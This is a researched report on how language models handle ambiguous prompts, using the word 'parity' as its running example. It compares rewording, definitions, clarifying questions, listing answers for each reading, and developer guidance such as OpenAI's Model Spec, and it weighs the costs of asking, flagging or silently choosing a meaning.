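| How a tester marks the answers | Before rewording | After rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Against the number reading | 70% | 100% |
| Against the count of 1s | 30% | 0% |
| Against what each user meant | 54% | 60% |

The same change in behaviour can score as a large gain or a large loss, depending on the answer key, but for users it is a small improvement. Rewording the prompt can't take the model past 60%, because the prompt doesn't contain the information needed to tell which of the two groups a user belongs to.

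Rewording several times doesn't solve this either. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4 reword a question about Lincoln's "even day", then reword the result twice more. In one of the two printed runs, the first two versions left the phrase unclear, but by the third version the question referred to the day of the month in both runs. The researchers treat this convergence as a strength. It helps when the model converges on what the user meant, but a model could converge on the wrong reading in the same way.

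A rewording can also change facts. Vicuna turned "Yesterday was April 30" into "If today is April 30", which moves the correct answer for tomorrow's date from 2 May to 1 May. Weaker models seem more prone to this. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), which uses reworded mathematics questions to train models, smaller versions of Qwen3 reworded questions faithfully less often. Training on rewordings from the smallest version, with 1.7 billion parameters, gave much worse results than training on those from the 32-billion-parameter version. *Small Language Model Helps Resolve Semantic Ambiguity of LLM Prompt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a small model to resolve ambiguity in prompts for a larger one. Such proposals call for caution, because a mistake by the small model changes the question the larger one answers.

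### Definitions and worked examples

Users can leave a question as it is and add a definition. Deng and colleagues did this in a task where a coin starts heads up and two people each either flip it or don't. "Flip" could mean "toss", which would make the result random, so the researchers added "Flip means reverse." The coin then ends heads up if the number of flips is even, so this is a parity problem even though it never uses the word "parity".

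Even with the definition, GPT-4 got only 75% of the original questions right. If the four combinations of flipping and not flipping were equally common, a model that answered "no" whenever anyone flipped the coin would get exactly 75%, because it would be wrong only when both people flipped it. Both wrong answers that the researchers print involve two flips. The definition appears to have settled what "flip" meant but left GPT-4 with trouble combining two flips. Asking it to reword and expand the question let it follow the coin through each step.

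Models don't always use the definitions they are given. In the translation study *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, they used a newly defined meaning in only 75% of their responses. But that test gave familiar words unfamiliar meanings, while a definition of "parity" only has to select a sense that the model already knows.

A prompt can also show which meaning is intended by including solved examples. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. The task was to label each sentence X or Y based on one of two features. "The duck is in the canyon", for instance, mentions both an animal and an outdoor place, and either could determine the label.

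In the first experiment, people and models saw two labelled sentences that fitted both features, then labelled a third. When the instruction didn't name the feature that mattered, people were right about half the time, except on a task about negation, where they picked the right feature every time. When the instruction named the feature, people were almost perfect. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, large models trained on human feedback, did nearly as well. The other models did poorly, including some of about the same size without that training.

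In the second experiment, the instruction didn't help and the number of labelled sentences grew from zero to twenty. Text-davinci-002 did better than the people but worse than an ideal learner that guesses until the examples rule out one feature and makes no mistakes after that. These models are obsolete, but the ideal learner shows how many examples a prompt needs.

The number and count readings of "parity" agree on half of all strings of a given length, so the chance that k randomly chosen examples all fit both readings is 1/2ᵏ, or 12.5% for three examples. One well-chosen example, such as "The parity of 100 is 1", works better. It rules out the odd-parity bit and the x86 flag, which would both be 0, and also the number reading if 1 stands for odd. Only the parity function and the even-parity bit remain, and those are always equal.

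Examples can also mislead a model about how to reach an answer. Deng and colleagues gave GPT-4 solved examples of joining the last letters of names, but changed the working to pick out first letters and left the correct final answers in place. GPT-4 got 78% of the four-name questions right with one such example and 52% with four. Adding the instruction to rephrase raised the score to about 95% in both cases. Without any examples, GPT-4 had scored only 21%, so even the flawed ones helped, probably because they showed it how to work letter by letter.

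### Is a more specific prompt always better?

Kim (2025), in *DETAIL Matters*, had GPT-4 write 30 detailed reasoning tasks, then write two progressively vaguer versions of each. With no further instructions on how to reason, GPT-4's accuracy was 60% on the vaguest versions and 83% on the detailed ones. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 34% to 68%. The benefit depended heavily on the type of task. Across the tests, accuracy rose from 45% to 92% on mathematical word problems, but only from 52% to 54% on decision-making scenarios.

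This doesn't show that resolving ambiguity caused the gains. Kim told GPT-4 to remove "guidance and constraints" from the prompts, so the vague versions may have lost hints about method and even facts needed for the answer. Nobody checked the tasks by hand, and there were only six of each type. "Count the 1s in the string 100 one at a time and say whether the total is even or odd" differs from "What is the parity of 100?" because it both fixes the meaning of "parity" and specifies how to count. Zhang and colleagues' tests on lists of letters showed that counting instructions can make a large difference without changing the meaning.

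Other studies show less benefit from adding detail. Schreiter (2025) tested prompts in science, law and medicine and found that making them more specific generally had no significant effect, though each model did best within a certain range of specificity. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2026) found that spelling out every requirement doesn't consistently help, because requirements can conflict and models can follow only a limited number. These results suggest that, for an ambiguous word, a short addition specifying the intended sense is better than a long list of details.

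The same study gives a reason not to rely on a model's default. Models met unstated requirements 41% of the time, but underspecified prompts were twice as likely to do worse after a change of model or wording. A company might use "parity" in a tool's prompt because its current model happens to count the 1s. If the next model checks whether the number itself is odd or even, the same prompt will fail.

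### Which words need rewording?

*What Makes a Good Query?* offers three rules for rewriting queries: add constraints such as a time or place, state the purpose, and always clarify words with several senses. The evidence comes from 369,837 queries that researchers at J.P. Morgan put to GPT-4o. Each query had six paraphrases. The researchers labelled a query risky if at least four paraphrases led to a wrong answer, borderline if one to three did, and safe if none did. They then used a statistical model to estimate how 17 linguistic features, along with measures such as query length, related to these labels.

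When the other features were the same, a word with several senses multiplied the odds of a worse label by 1.10 (its odds ratio), and lack of specificity multiplied them by 2.38. About 31% of all the queries were risky. Starting from that level, a word with several senses would raise the chance to 33%, and lack of specificity would raise it to 52%.

Ambiguous words may matter more than this result suggests. The language model that labelled the queries had instructions with examples that treated words as ambiguous even when the context settled their meaning, so many harmless words may have diluted the result. The definition of "lack of specificity" also includes queries with several plausible interpretations and nothing to decide between them, which describes "What is the parity of 100?" well, so much of the harm done by ambiguous words may have been counted under that feature instead. The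 researchers didn't test whether rewriting a query improved the answer, so their third rule is sensible but has little direct support.

A narrower approach is to find the words that cause the uncertainty. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) describes ShaQ, a method with three components. One marks the ambiguous parts of a question, another writes possible assumptions about each part, and the last answers the question under a given set of assumptions. ShaQ then uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, to divide the uncertainty among the parts. A part's share is how much clarifying it reduces the uncertainty, averaged over every possible order of clarifying the parts.

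"The parity of 11" is ambiguous in two ways. "Parity" may refer to the number or to its count of 1s, and "11" may be the decimal number eleven or two binary digits. The number is odd in either notation. Eleven in binary is 1011, which has three 1s, so its count is also odd. The answer is "even" only if "parity" refers to the count of 1s and "11" is two binary digits. If all four combinations are equally likely, the uncertainty about the answer is 0.81 bits. Clarifying either part first removes 0.31 bits on average, and clarifying the other then removes the remaining 0.50. Averaged over the two orders, each part accounts for about 0.41 bits.

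The result is different for 100. The number is even whether it is read as binary or decimal, and the count of 1s is odd in both cases, because decimal 100 is 1100100 in binary. All of the uncertainty, 1 bit, comes from the word "parity", so explaining the notation would not reduce it.

The method depends on the first component finding the words that make a question ambiguous. This is hard to check on AmbigQA, which supplies the correct answers but doesn't mark those words. If a language model misses the second sense of "parity", it won't mark the word, and the calculation will attribute no uncertainty to it.

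### Why one wording can mislead an evaluator

Instructions that mean the same thing can produce different scores. Deng and colleagues tried five versions of the instruction to rephrase and respond. Average accuracy across the ten tasks varied only from 87% to 90%, but accuracy on the four-name task ranged from 75% to 87%.

Asking the same question more often doesn't remove this source of error. Suppose that an evaluator uses k wordings and asks each one m times. If σ_w is the spread of the true scores across wordings and σ_r is the spread of single answers to the same wording, the standard error of the average is roughly:

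√(σ_w²/k + σ_r²/(km))

More repetitions shrink only the second term. With invented but plausible values of 8 percentage points for σ_w and 50 for σ_r, asking one wording 200 times gives a standard error of 8.7 points. Asking ten wordings 20 times each also takes 200 requests but lowers the error to 4.3 points.

Averaging over paraphrases helps only if the question has one meaning. A single ambiguous word can make the results of an alignment test, which checks for behaviour such as dishonesty or a willingness to help with wrongdoing, badly misleading. Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether it would sanction an employee's fraud. "Sanction" can mean approve or punish, so "no" is reassuring if the model reads it as "approve" but alarming if it reads it as "punish". Averaging over ten paraphrases that all kept the word would give a precise result, but it would mix answers to two opposite questions.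 The evaluator would have to ask separately whether the model would approve the fraud and whether it would punish the employee.

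## Asking a question, or answering for each meaning

Rewording a question helps only users who know it is ambiguous. For other users, the model has to ask which meaning they intended or give an answer for each. Models seldom do either on their own, so researchers have designed prompts and training methods to make them do so.

### Detect, ask, answer

*CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) describes an early procedure for asking clarifying questions. The program gives the model a few sample questions, each labelled as ambiguous or not, followed by the user's question. The probability the model assigns to the label "True" (ambiguous) is the ambiguity score. If the score is high, the program adds a line introducing a clarifying question, and the model writes the question. After the user replies, the model answers using the whole exchange.

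Kuhn and colleagues tested this on 200 trivia questions and a vaguer version of each. "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" A language model that could see the original question played the user. The table gives the results for OpenAI's text-davinci-002. In the last column, a correct answer to a clear question counts as 0.8 instead of 1 if the model asked a needless clarifying question first.

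| Method | Correct | Correct, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 34.3% | 34.3% |
| Tell the model to ask if the question is ambiguous | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Always ask | 53.5% | 48.3% |
| CLAM | 54.8% | 54.4% |

CLAM was barely more accurate than the version that always asked for clarification, but it asked far fewer needless questions. The scores imply that it asked needlessly before 7 of its correct answers to the clear questions, compared with 105 for the version that always asked.

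The sample questions came from the same collection as the test, so they showed the model what kind of gap to look for. One mentioned "this ocean" and another "the multinational corporation", without naming either. Underspecified questions like these would do little to alert a model to the two senses of "parity".

### INTENT-SIM on a parity question

Some ambiguities aren't worth asking the user about. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the example "She's from Boston", which could refer to Boston, Georgia, but hardly ever does. Asking also doesn't help when the model doesn't know the relevant fact. The paper's method, INTENT-SIM, therefore measures how much users' intentions are likely to vary, rather than how much the model's answers vary.

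The model generates its most likely clarifying question, then generates ten answers to it in the role of the user, at a temperature of 0.5. A smaller model groups the answers that mean the same thing. The score is the entropy of the answers across these groups, and the system sends the user a clarifying question for the prompts with the highest scores. In one of Zhang and Choi's examples, the task is to translate "There, on the trunk." The clarifying question is what type of trunk the user means, and 60% of the simulated answers describe the back of a car, while 40% describe a box or chest.

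Suppose a user asks "What is the parity of 100?", the model drafts a question about whether they mean the number or its count of 1s, and seven of ten simulated users choose the number. The entropy of a 70–30 split is about 0.88 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two groups, so the system would probably ask the user. But the entropy depends on which clarifying question the model happens to write.

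| Clarifying question | Simulated replies | Entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you mean the number or the count of 1s?" | 7 number, 3 count | 0.88 bits | The system asks, and the reply settles the answer |
| "Is 100 in decimal or binary?" | 7 decimal, 3 binary | 0.88 bits | The system asks, but the reply settles nothing |
| "Do you want to know if 100 is even or odd?" | 10 yes | 0 bits | The system doesn't ask |

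The second question is useless because the notation makes no difference for 100. The method would also produce a needless question about 11000, because users would still mean different things although the answer is "even" either way.

The low temperature makes rare meanings less likely to appear. If the choice between two readings depended on one token, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 would reduce the rarer one to about 1%. The chance of seeing it at least once in ten simulated replies would then be about 12%.

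Zhang and Choi tested INTENT-SIM with GPT-3 and two Llama 2 models, all now obsolete. To separate the decision to ask from the skill of asking, they gave GPT-3.5 all the readings and had it write both the clarifying questions and the users' replies. With these questions and replies, GPT-3's accuracy on AmbigQA rose from 52% to 62% when common readings counted for more, and from 23% to 41% when every reading counted equally. Users who mean something unusual therefore have the most to gain from a clarifying question.

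INTENT-SIM was less successful at choosing when to ask. The researchers measured how often it gave a higher score to a prompt that clarification would fix than to one it wouldn't. Random guessing would get this right half the time, for a result of 0.5. INTENT-SIM beat the other methods in four of six combinations of model and task, but its best result was 0.63. In that case, measuring the variation in the model's answers did almost as well.

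The translation task is the closest to "parity", because all the ambiguities the researchers examined in it came from words with several senses. Clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy on the ambiguous sentences from 50% to 86%, but INTENT-SIM scored 0.51. When clarification was limited to 30% of the sentences, INTENT-SIM achieved 24% of the possible gain, less than expected from choosing sentences at random.

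### An answer for each reading

A model can avoid the extra turn by listing the possible meanings and giving an answer for each. Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B to do this with reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 replies to each training prompt, a program scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The program needs only a list of correct answers, so nobody has to write out the meanings.

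The scoring rule depends on whether the prompt is ambiguous. Let A be the set of correct answers, P the set of answers in the reply, and m the number of matches between them, with each answer used at most once. For questions about a passage, a match can also earn partial credit for shared words.

Ambiguous prompt: recall = m / |A|

Clear prompt: precision = m / |P|

The table applies these rules to "What is the parity of 100?", which has two correct answers, and to "Is the number of 1s in the string 100 even or odd?", which has one.

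| Answers in the reply | Ambiguous question (recall) | Clear question (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| even | 1/2 | 0 |
| odd | 1/2 | 1 |
| even and odd | 1 | 1/2 |

If the program scored every prompt by recall, a reply with both answers would always get full marks, and the model would learn to list alternative answers even when the question is clear. If it scored every prompt by precision, "odd" alone would get full marks on both questions. A second answer could never raise the score and might lower it, so the model would learn to give only one.

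Saparina and Lapata don't report training with only one of the rewards, but they did change the balance between them. Most questions in their data were clear, so they repeated the ambiguous ones until these outnumbered the clear ones three to one. Without this repetition, the model mostly learned to give one answer. It gave every correct answer to only 16% of the ambiguous questions about passages, compared with 61% with the repetition, and to 9% of those about databases, compared with 74%.

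The next table compares the trained model with others. "Complete" is the share of ambiguous questions for which a model gave every correct answer, and "precise" is the share of correct answers among those it gave to clear questions.

| Model | Passages: complete | Passages: precise | Databases: complete | Databases: precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, told to list readings | 45.5% | 40.6% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
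| Qwen3 235B with reasoning, told to list readings | 50.4% | 47.2% | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to imitate correct replies | 20.3% | 70.6% | 58.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained with the two rewards | 61.0% | 40.7% | 74.1% | 74.7% |

The gains on databases are very large. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting and with the same instruction to list readings, gave complete replies to only 16% of the ambiguous database questions. But on passages, the precision reward didn't stop the trained model from adding needless alternatives. About 59% of its answers to clear questions were wrong or unnecessary, the same as before training.

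Asking an ordinary model the same question several times is a poor substitute for a list of answers for each meaning. With a plain prompt, Qwen3 4B never asked for clarification or mentioned an ambiguity. Taking ten answers instead of one raised the share of complete results from 11% to 19% on passages, but the share stayed at zero on databases.

"Parity" would expose a weakness in the rewards, because the program checks the answers but not the readings attached to them. A reply that wrongly called 100 odd as a number and even by its count of 1s would get full marks. Saparina and Lapata had people judge whether the reading fitted the answer in 172 pairs, and about nine in ten judgements were "yes". But the answers in their data were phrases and database queries, which are much harder to match by luck than "even" or "odd".

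They also used the trained model's readings to write clarifying questions, and had another model give every plausible reply, as different users might. This produced complete results for 55% of the passage questions and 63% of the database questions, compared with 61% and 74% for lists. A list can also help users who couldn't answer a clarifying question. A student who has just come across the word "parity" may not know how to describe the sense they need, but may recognise it in a list.

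### Preference training with "it"

A model trained on one kind of ambiguity may get better at others. In *It Depends*, Ellinger and Groh (2025) studied this with conversations in which the user asks for a sentence about each of several things, such as a helicopter, an owl and a drum, and then asks "Why can it fly?" "It" could mean the helicopter or the owl, but not the drum. They wrote 227 conversations with two possible meanings of "it" and 52 with only one, and translated them from English into four other languages.

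A reply counted as correct if it asked for clarification, hedged while naming at least one of the things the word could mean, or answered for both meanings. In English, GPT-4o's replies were correct in 81% of the ambiguous conversations and Llama 3.1 8B's in 15%. When the user added "Respond in simple language", GPT-4o's score fell to 18%.

Across all five languages, GPT-4o hedged in 35% of its replies to the ordinary prompts and asked for clarification in 5%. When the prompts also asked for simple language, these figures fell to 1.7% and 0.1%. An instruction about style can therefore remove most hedges and requests for clarification without forbidding them.

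Telling GPT-4o to reason first, and to ask if the question was still ambiguous, didn't help with ordinary prompts. Its score in English fell from 81% to 44%, because about half the time it settled on one of the two meanings.

Ellinger and Groh then trained Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. In nearly all of the 1,388 pairs, the rejected reply was one of Llama's own mistakes, and the preferred reply came from another model and named everything "it" could mean and nothing else. The training questions taken from their conversations were all about flying, while the test used other properties, such as being able to swim or being made of wood.

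| Llama 3.1 8B's replies to ambiguous questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, ordinary prompt | 13% | 96% |
| Correct, simple language | 14% | 92% |
| Correct and naming exactly the possible things, ordinary prompt | 4% | 41% |

The jump to 96% is less impressive than it looks because every clarifying question counted as correct. After training, the model asked for clarification in 60% of its replies to ordinary prompts and hedged in 36%. A model that always replied "Which one do you mean?" would have scored 100%. The last row is a better measure because the replies counted there show that the model had worked out what "it" could mean.

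The researchers also tested the trained model on an existing homonym benchmark, in which the model must define an ambiguous word without context. A reply passes if it gives several definitions or points out the ambiguity.

| Language | Ordinary prompt, before → after | Simple language, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97% → 98% | 64% → 61% |
| French | 15% → 98% | 8% → 73% |
| Arabic | 11% → 94% | 6% → 72% |
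| Russian | 7% → 100% | 2% → 79% |
| Chinese | 5% → 84% | 8% → 64% |

Training on "it" clearly changed how the model handled ambiguous words in four of the languages. In English, the model had almost no room to improve on the ordinary prompt, and it got slightly worse when the user asked for simple language. The benchmark tests only questions like "What does 'parity' mean?", which invite a list of senses. Answering these is easier than noticing an ambiguity in passing, as in "What is the parity of 100?", where the user expects a single answer.

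### Needless questions and wrong questions

The trained Llama model also began to hedge and ask for clarification when "it" could mean only one thing. Only nine of the 1,388 training pairs came from such conversations, so the model had few chances to learn when a question was unnecessary. Saparina and Lapata had the opposite problem before they rebalanced their data. Most of their questions were unambiguous, and the model stopped giving alternatives. In both cases, the mix of training examples strongly affected how readily the model treated a prompt as ambiguous.

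Older models made both errors without any such training. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) is a test of about 12,000 queries, including some with ambiguous words and names. For example, "Tell me about the source of Nile" could be about the river or a board game called *Source of the Nile*. The smaller models in the test tended to call clear queries ambiguous. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version of ChatGPT available at the time, correctly judged whether a query was ambiguous in only 54% of cases, little better than guessing.

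When ChatGPT had to write clarifying questions, human raters found only about half of them helpful. Zhang, Qin and colleagues sorted 400 of the unhelpful ones by what had gone wrong. Apart from replies in the wrong format, they found three types of failure, shown here with invented questions about the parity of 100.

| What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The question is about the wrong aspect | "Is 100 in decimal or binary?" |
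| The question is too vague to answer usefully | "Could you tell me more about what you need?" |
| The user has already given the information | "Which number's parity do you want?" |

For queries with ambiguous wording, most of the failures were vague questions or questions the user had already answered. For queries that left out a detail such as a time or place, about half of the failures were questions about the wrong aspect. Saparina and Lapata also found questions about the wrong aspect when they examined why asking had done worse than listing.

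Even a good clarifying question can fail if the reply is ambiguous. In another of Kuhn and colleagues' tests, a name in the original question could refer to two people or things. The model's clarifying question was appropriate 99% of the time, but the simulated user's reply resolved the ambiguity only 68% of the time, because some replies fitted both. A user who is asked whether "parity" refers to the number itself or to its count of 1s might similarly reply "I mean in binary", which fits both readings.

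### How well do people ask?

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, compared how well models and people find out what a user wants. A POMDP is a mathematical model of acting when part of the situation is hidden. Here, the user's goal is hidden, and the assistant sees only the conversation.

A language model played a user who had one specific task in mind, such as buying a particular toy excavator, but started with a vague request like "I need something to keep him busy". The assistant could talk to the user for up to 15 turns before starting the task. After each turn, in a separate conversation, it ranked 15 possible tasks. It succeeded if the user's task ranked first when it stopped asking. Guessing would succeed about 7% of the time.

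Fourteen models succeeded on average 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in command-line tasks. Fifty people who took the assistant's role succeeded 48% of the time, but that figure isn't directly comparable because they did only shopping tasks, with just five products, and their simulated users started with more detailed requests.

On the same five products and the more detailed requests, the best model, GLM-5.1, succeeded 37% of the time and the median model about 25%. People beat GLM-5.1 by 11 points, but the standard error was about 9, so the difference could be due to chance. Their lead over a typical model is more convincing, although it varied by product. Nearly every model did better than people at finding the right dog treats, which people did 67% of the time.

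To find out why people did better overall, Dai and colleagues had the models guess the product from the people's conversations. The models' median success rate rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The models could use good answers, so their main weakness was getting users to provide them.

Asking more often did not ensure success. GPT-5.4 usually stopped after one or two turns, while Qwen3.5 9B took between six and nine on average and still succeeded only 16% of the time on shopping tasks with vague requests. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3.5 9B's score on a similar set of shopping tasks from 15% to 24% and cut the share of cases in which it was confident but wrong from 53% to 19%. All the models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so they might ask better questions with more reasoning.

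### Simulated users and technical terms

Most of these results come from simulated users, and people mainly checked or rated the models' work.

| Study | Who answered the clarifying questions | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | a language model that knew the full question | checked the questions and replies |
| Zhang and Choi | GPT-3.5, which knew every reading | labelled the original data |
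| Saparina and Lapata | Qwen3 235B | judged whether readings fitted answers |
| Ellinger and Groh | nobody | checked how a model had classified 500 replies |
| Zhang, Qin and colleagues | nobody | rated the clarifying questions |
| Dai and colleagues | a language model, and people in a separate check | played the assistant, and the user in the check |

In the separate check by Dai and colleagues, three models identified the right product 41% of the time with human users and 42% with simulated ones. This suggests that simulated users are a reasonable stand-in for shoppers who know what they want. The human users were describing tasks they had already completed, so the check can't show how well simulated users represent undecided ones.

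None of these studies tested technical terms as a separate group. The homonym benchmark and part of CLAMBER cover ambiguous words, but the other tests are mostly about missing details, pronouns, sentence structure or unstated goals. The command-line tasks are technical, but the assistant had to work out the user's goal, not the meaning of a term.

Ambiguity in technical terms may be harder to detect because their senses can be close. The two meanings of "trunk" are easy to tell apart, but INTENT-SIM's grouping model might put "the parity of the bits" and "the parity bit" in the same group. For 11000, the parity of the bits is 0 but the parity bit is 1 under odd parity, so the system could miss an ambiguity that changes the answer.

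## When to choose, when to say so and when to ask

A model that can ask a clarifying question, or answer for each meaning, still has to decide when to do so. Often it should choose one meaning without saying so. A midwife who asks a model to explain "parity 2" on a maternity chart doesn't need to be told what parity means in computing. The decision is harder for prompts like "What is the parity of 100?", which a reader could reasonably take in either of two ways.

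### The case for answering without comment

The argument for choosing a meaning without saying so is that most ambiguities have one dominant reading, that questions take up the user's time, and that people also resolve most ambiguity without comment.

Everyday requests support the claim about dominant readings. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, July 2026) gives the example of asking a friend to get you coffee. The friend will pour or buy a cup and won't bring a bag of raw beans, although you didn't rule that out. Similarly, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, tells models to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and to avoid trivial questions.

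This is true of most words in most prompts, but least so in the cases where a flag would help most. For example, neither reading of "the parity of 100" clearly dominates. A reading can also dominate among users in general but not in a particular group. Most people may think of the number, while nearly all students on an error-detection course may mean the count of 1s.

A user who is asked a question has to read it, understand it and reply before getting anything useful. OpenAI also warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions may, over time, get used to approving everything. These drawbacks of asking hardly apply to flagging the chosen meaning. "As a number, 100 is even" is only three words longer than "100 is even" and doesn't need another turn.

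The comparison with people is partly right. If languages are efficient because they leave out what context supplies, listeners must constantly be choosing meanings without saying so. Schneier and Raghavan also say that no request can exclude every unwanted reading. They quote an exchange from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores in which one person asks if there is any water in the refrigerator and the other says yes, counting the water in the cells of the eggplant.

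Schneier and Raghavan write that a competent person usually knows enough to get a request right, or else knows to ask. They also note that misunderstandings become more likely the more two people differ in age, culture and background. A model often knows less about the user than a colleague would, and in a text conversation it can't see when the user looks puzzled.

### The case against

The main objection to choosing a meaning silently is that the user can't see the choice. This is more serious when the answer contains no clue to the meaning chosen. If someone in Minnesota asks about colleges in Rochester and gets a list for Rochester, New York, they will probably notice the mistake from the names. The answer "even" to a question about parity contains no such clue. The user could ask which meaning the model used, but only someone who already suspects an ambiguity would think to do so.

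Failing to mention a second reading can also be a matter of honesty. OpenAI tells its models not to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. A model might break that rule if it recognised both readings of 100 and gave only one, but not if it never noticed the second.

Another objection is that a fluent answer invites trust. OpenAI ranks a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome, below a hedged wrong answer or no answer. That ranking is a statement of what the company wants from its models, not evidence of how users react. It also places a confident right answer above a hedged right one, which gives models a reason not to add doubt where there is none. But a model can flag which meaning it chose without expressing doubt, as in "As a number, 100 is even."

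Finally, the error may surface late or in a form that hides its cause. Suppose an engineer asks a model for code that adds a parity bit, and the model defaults to even parity. If the receiving device expects odd parity, it will report an error in every message that arrives intact. The engineer may spend an afternoon checking the cable before suspecting the word "parity". In casual conversation, the user might notice the same kind of mistake by the next message, and it would do little harm. The model often lacks the information to distinguish these situations because the user hasn't said what the answer is for.

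### Comparing the costs

A simple calculation can weigh these arguments against each other. Let p be the chance that the reading the model assumes is the one the user meant. An unnoticed error costs L. Stating the assumption costs s, mostly in reading time, and if the assumption is wrong, the user notices and the error costs only d. A clarifying question costs c. The expected costs are:

Answer silently: (1 − p)L

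Answer and state the assumption: s + (1 − p)d

Ask first: c

The table uses illustrative values, which can be read as minutes of the user's time: L = 20, s = 0.3, d = 4 and c = 3. In the last two columns, the model takes an action that nobody can undo, so stating the assumption afterwards doesn't reduce the damage, and d is 20, the same as L.

| Policy | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9, can't be undone | p = 0.5, can't be undone |
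|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer silently | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| State the assumption | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 10.3 |
| Ask first | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When the user can correct a mistake, stating the assumption has the lowest expected loss at both values of p. It is better than silence unless p is above about 0.98, since s/(L − d) is 0.3/16, or just under 2%. Asking is better than stating only when p is below about 0.33. With two readings, p is at least 0.5 if the model assumes the likelier one, so stating is better. With four equally likely senses, p is 0.25, and the expected loss is 3 for asking and 3.3 for stating.

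The results differ for irreversible actions, where asking has by far the lowest expected loss at p = 0.5. At p = 0.9, acting silently has the lowest expected loss, which looks reckless. This happens because L is still only 20, although mistakes that nobody can undo are often much more harmful than others. If L and d are both 200, acting silently at p = 0.9 has an expected loss of 20, and asking has a lower expected loss until p reaches 0.985.

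The calculation also shows when a model can reasonably choose a meaning without saying so. Suppose a long request contains ten small ambiguities, and the model is 99% sure of its reading of each. Resolving them all silently has an expected loss of 2, compared with 3.4 for flagging them all. With ten flags to read, the user might also miss the one that mattered.

A reply that answers both readings may be better still. "Even as a number, odd if you mean the count of 1s" might take 0.5 in reading time whatever the user meant, which is less than stating one assumption takes at either value of p in the table. This works for 100 because each answer is one word. Two versions of a long report would take far more time to read.

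The table overstates the benefit of clarifying questions because it assumes that every reply resolves the ambiguity. In Kuhn and colleagues' test with ambiguous names, only 68% of the simulated user's replies did. If the model has to guess in the other 32% of cases, asking at p = 0.5 has an expected loss of 3 + 0.32 × 10, or 6.2. That is still better than choosing a meaning silently, but much worse than stating the assumption, provided the user can correct a mistake.

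A bigger problem is that the rule needs an estimate of p, which the model may not have. Existing methods for deciding when to ask have often done little better than chance. Suppose a model estimates a 99% chance that the user means the number reading, when only 60% of users do. It will calculate an expected loss of 0.2 for staying silent and 0.34 for stating its assumption, so it will stay silent. The true expected losses are 8 for staying silent and 1.9 for stating the assumption.

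Mistakes in the other direction do much less harm, since a model that states an unnecessary assumption loses at most 0.3. A model with a poor estimate of p should therefore lean towards stating its assumptions. But a model that never noticed the other reading is in effect using p = 1, so it won't flag anything under any version of the rule.

### What developers tell models to do

In its 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI tells models to make a similar calculation without numbers, weighing how bad a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of asking. Models should first try to fill the gap from context or trusted sources, such as the user's files. If that fails, they should usually attempt the task and mention what information would improve the result, unless a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too unclear.

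The examples show how the choice depends on p. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume New York, say so and invite a correction. OpenAI counts asking "New York or Minnesota?" as a mistake. When a user asks for the roster of "the Giants", which could be any of three sports teams, the model should ask which one or cover them all. But if its memory shows that the user supports the San Francisco team, it can give that team's roster. "What is the parity of 100?" is more like the question about the Giants, except that the model can cover both meanings in a single line.

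A model can sometimes say what it assumed even when the prompt strictly limits the output. For example, a developer asks a model to translate some Python code into JavaScript and return only valid code. The model can't ask where the code will run, so it names the environment it assumed in a comment at the top. It couldn't add such a note if the prompt allowed only an integer.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five levels of authority, from root at the top to guideline at the bottom. The general instruction to give a robust answer or a safe guess, stating assumptions where appropriate, is at the root level. The detailed advice on when to ask is only a guideline, so other instructions can override it more easily.

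OpenAI has updated the *Model Spec* several times since October 2025. The version of 29 October 2026 puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example about comparing job offers, in which the model may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new text similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for difficult cases.

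Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Anthropic gives a similar warning in *Claude’s constitution*, its statement of how its models should behave, and attributes the gap to the difficulty of training.

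OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* for developers includes an instruction to "choose the simplest valid interpretation" when an instruction is ambiguous. It is part of a sample prompt for designing web pages and apps, where GPT-5.2 tended to build more than the developer had asked for. The lines around it prohibit extra features and invented colours. In that setting, the simplest interpretation leaves the least to remove, and the developer can see the result on the screen. The instruction is therefore not general advice to choose a meaning without saying so.

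The instruction would be a poor rule for "parity". Checking whether 100 is even is simpler than counting its 1s, but that doesn't make it more likely to be what the user meant.

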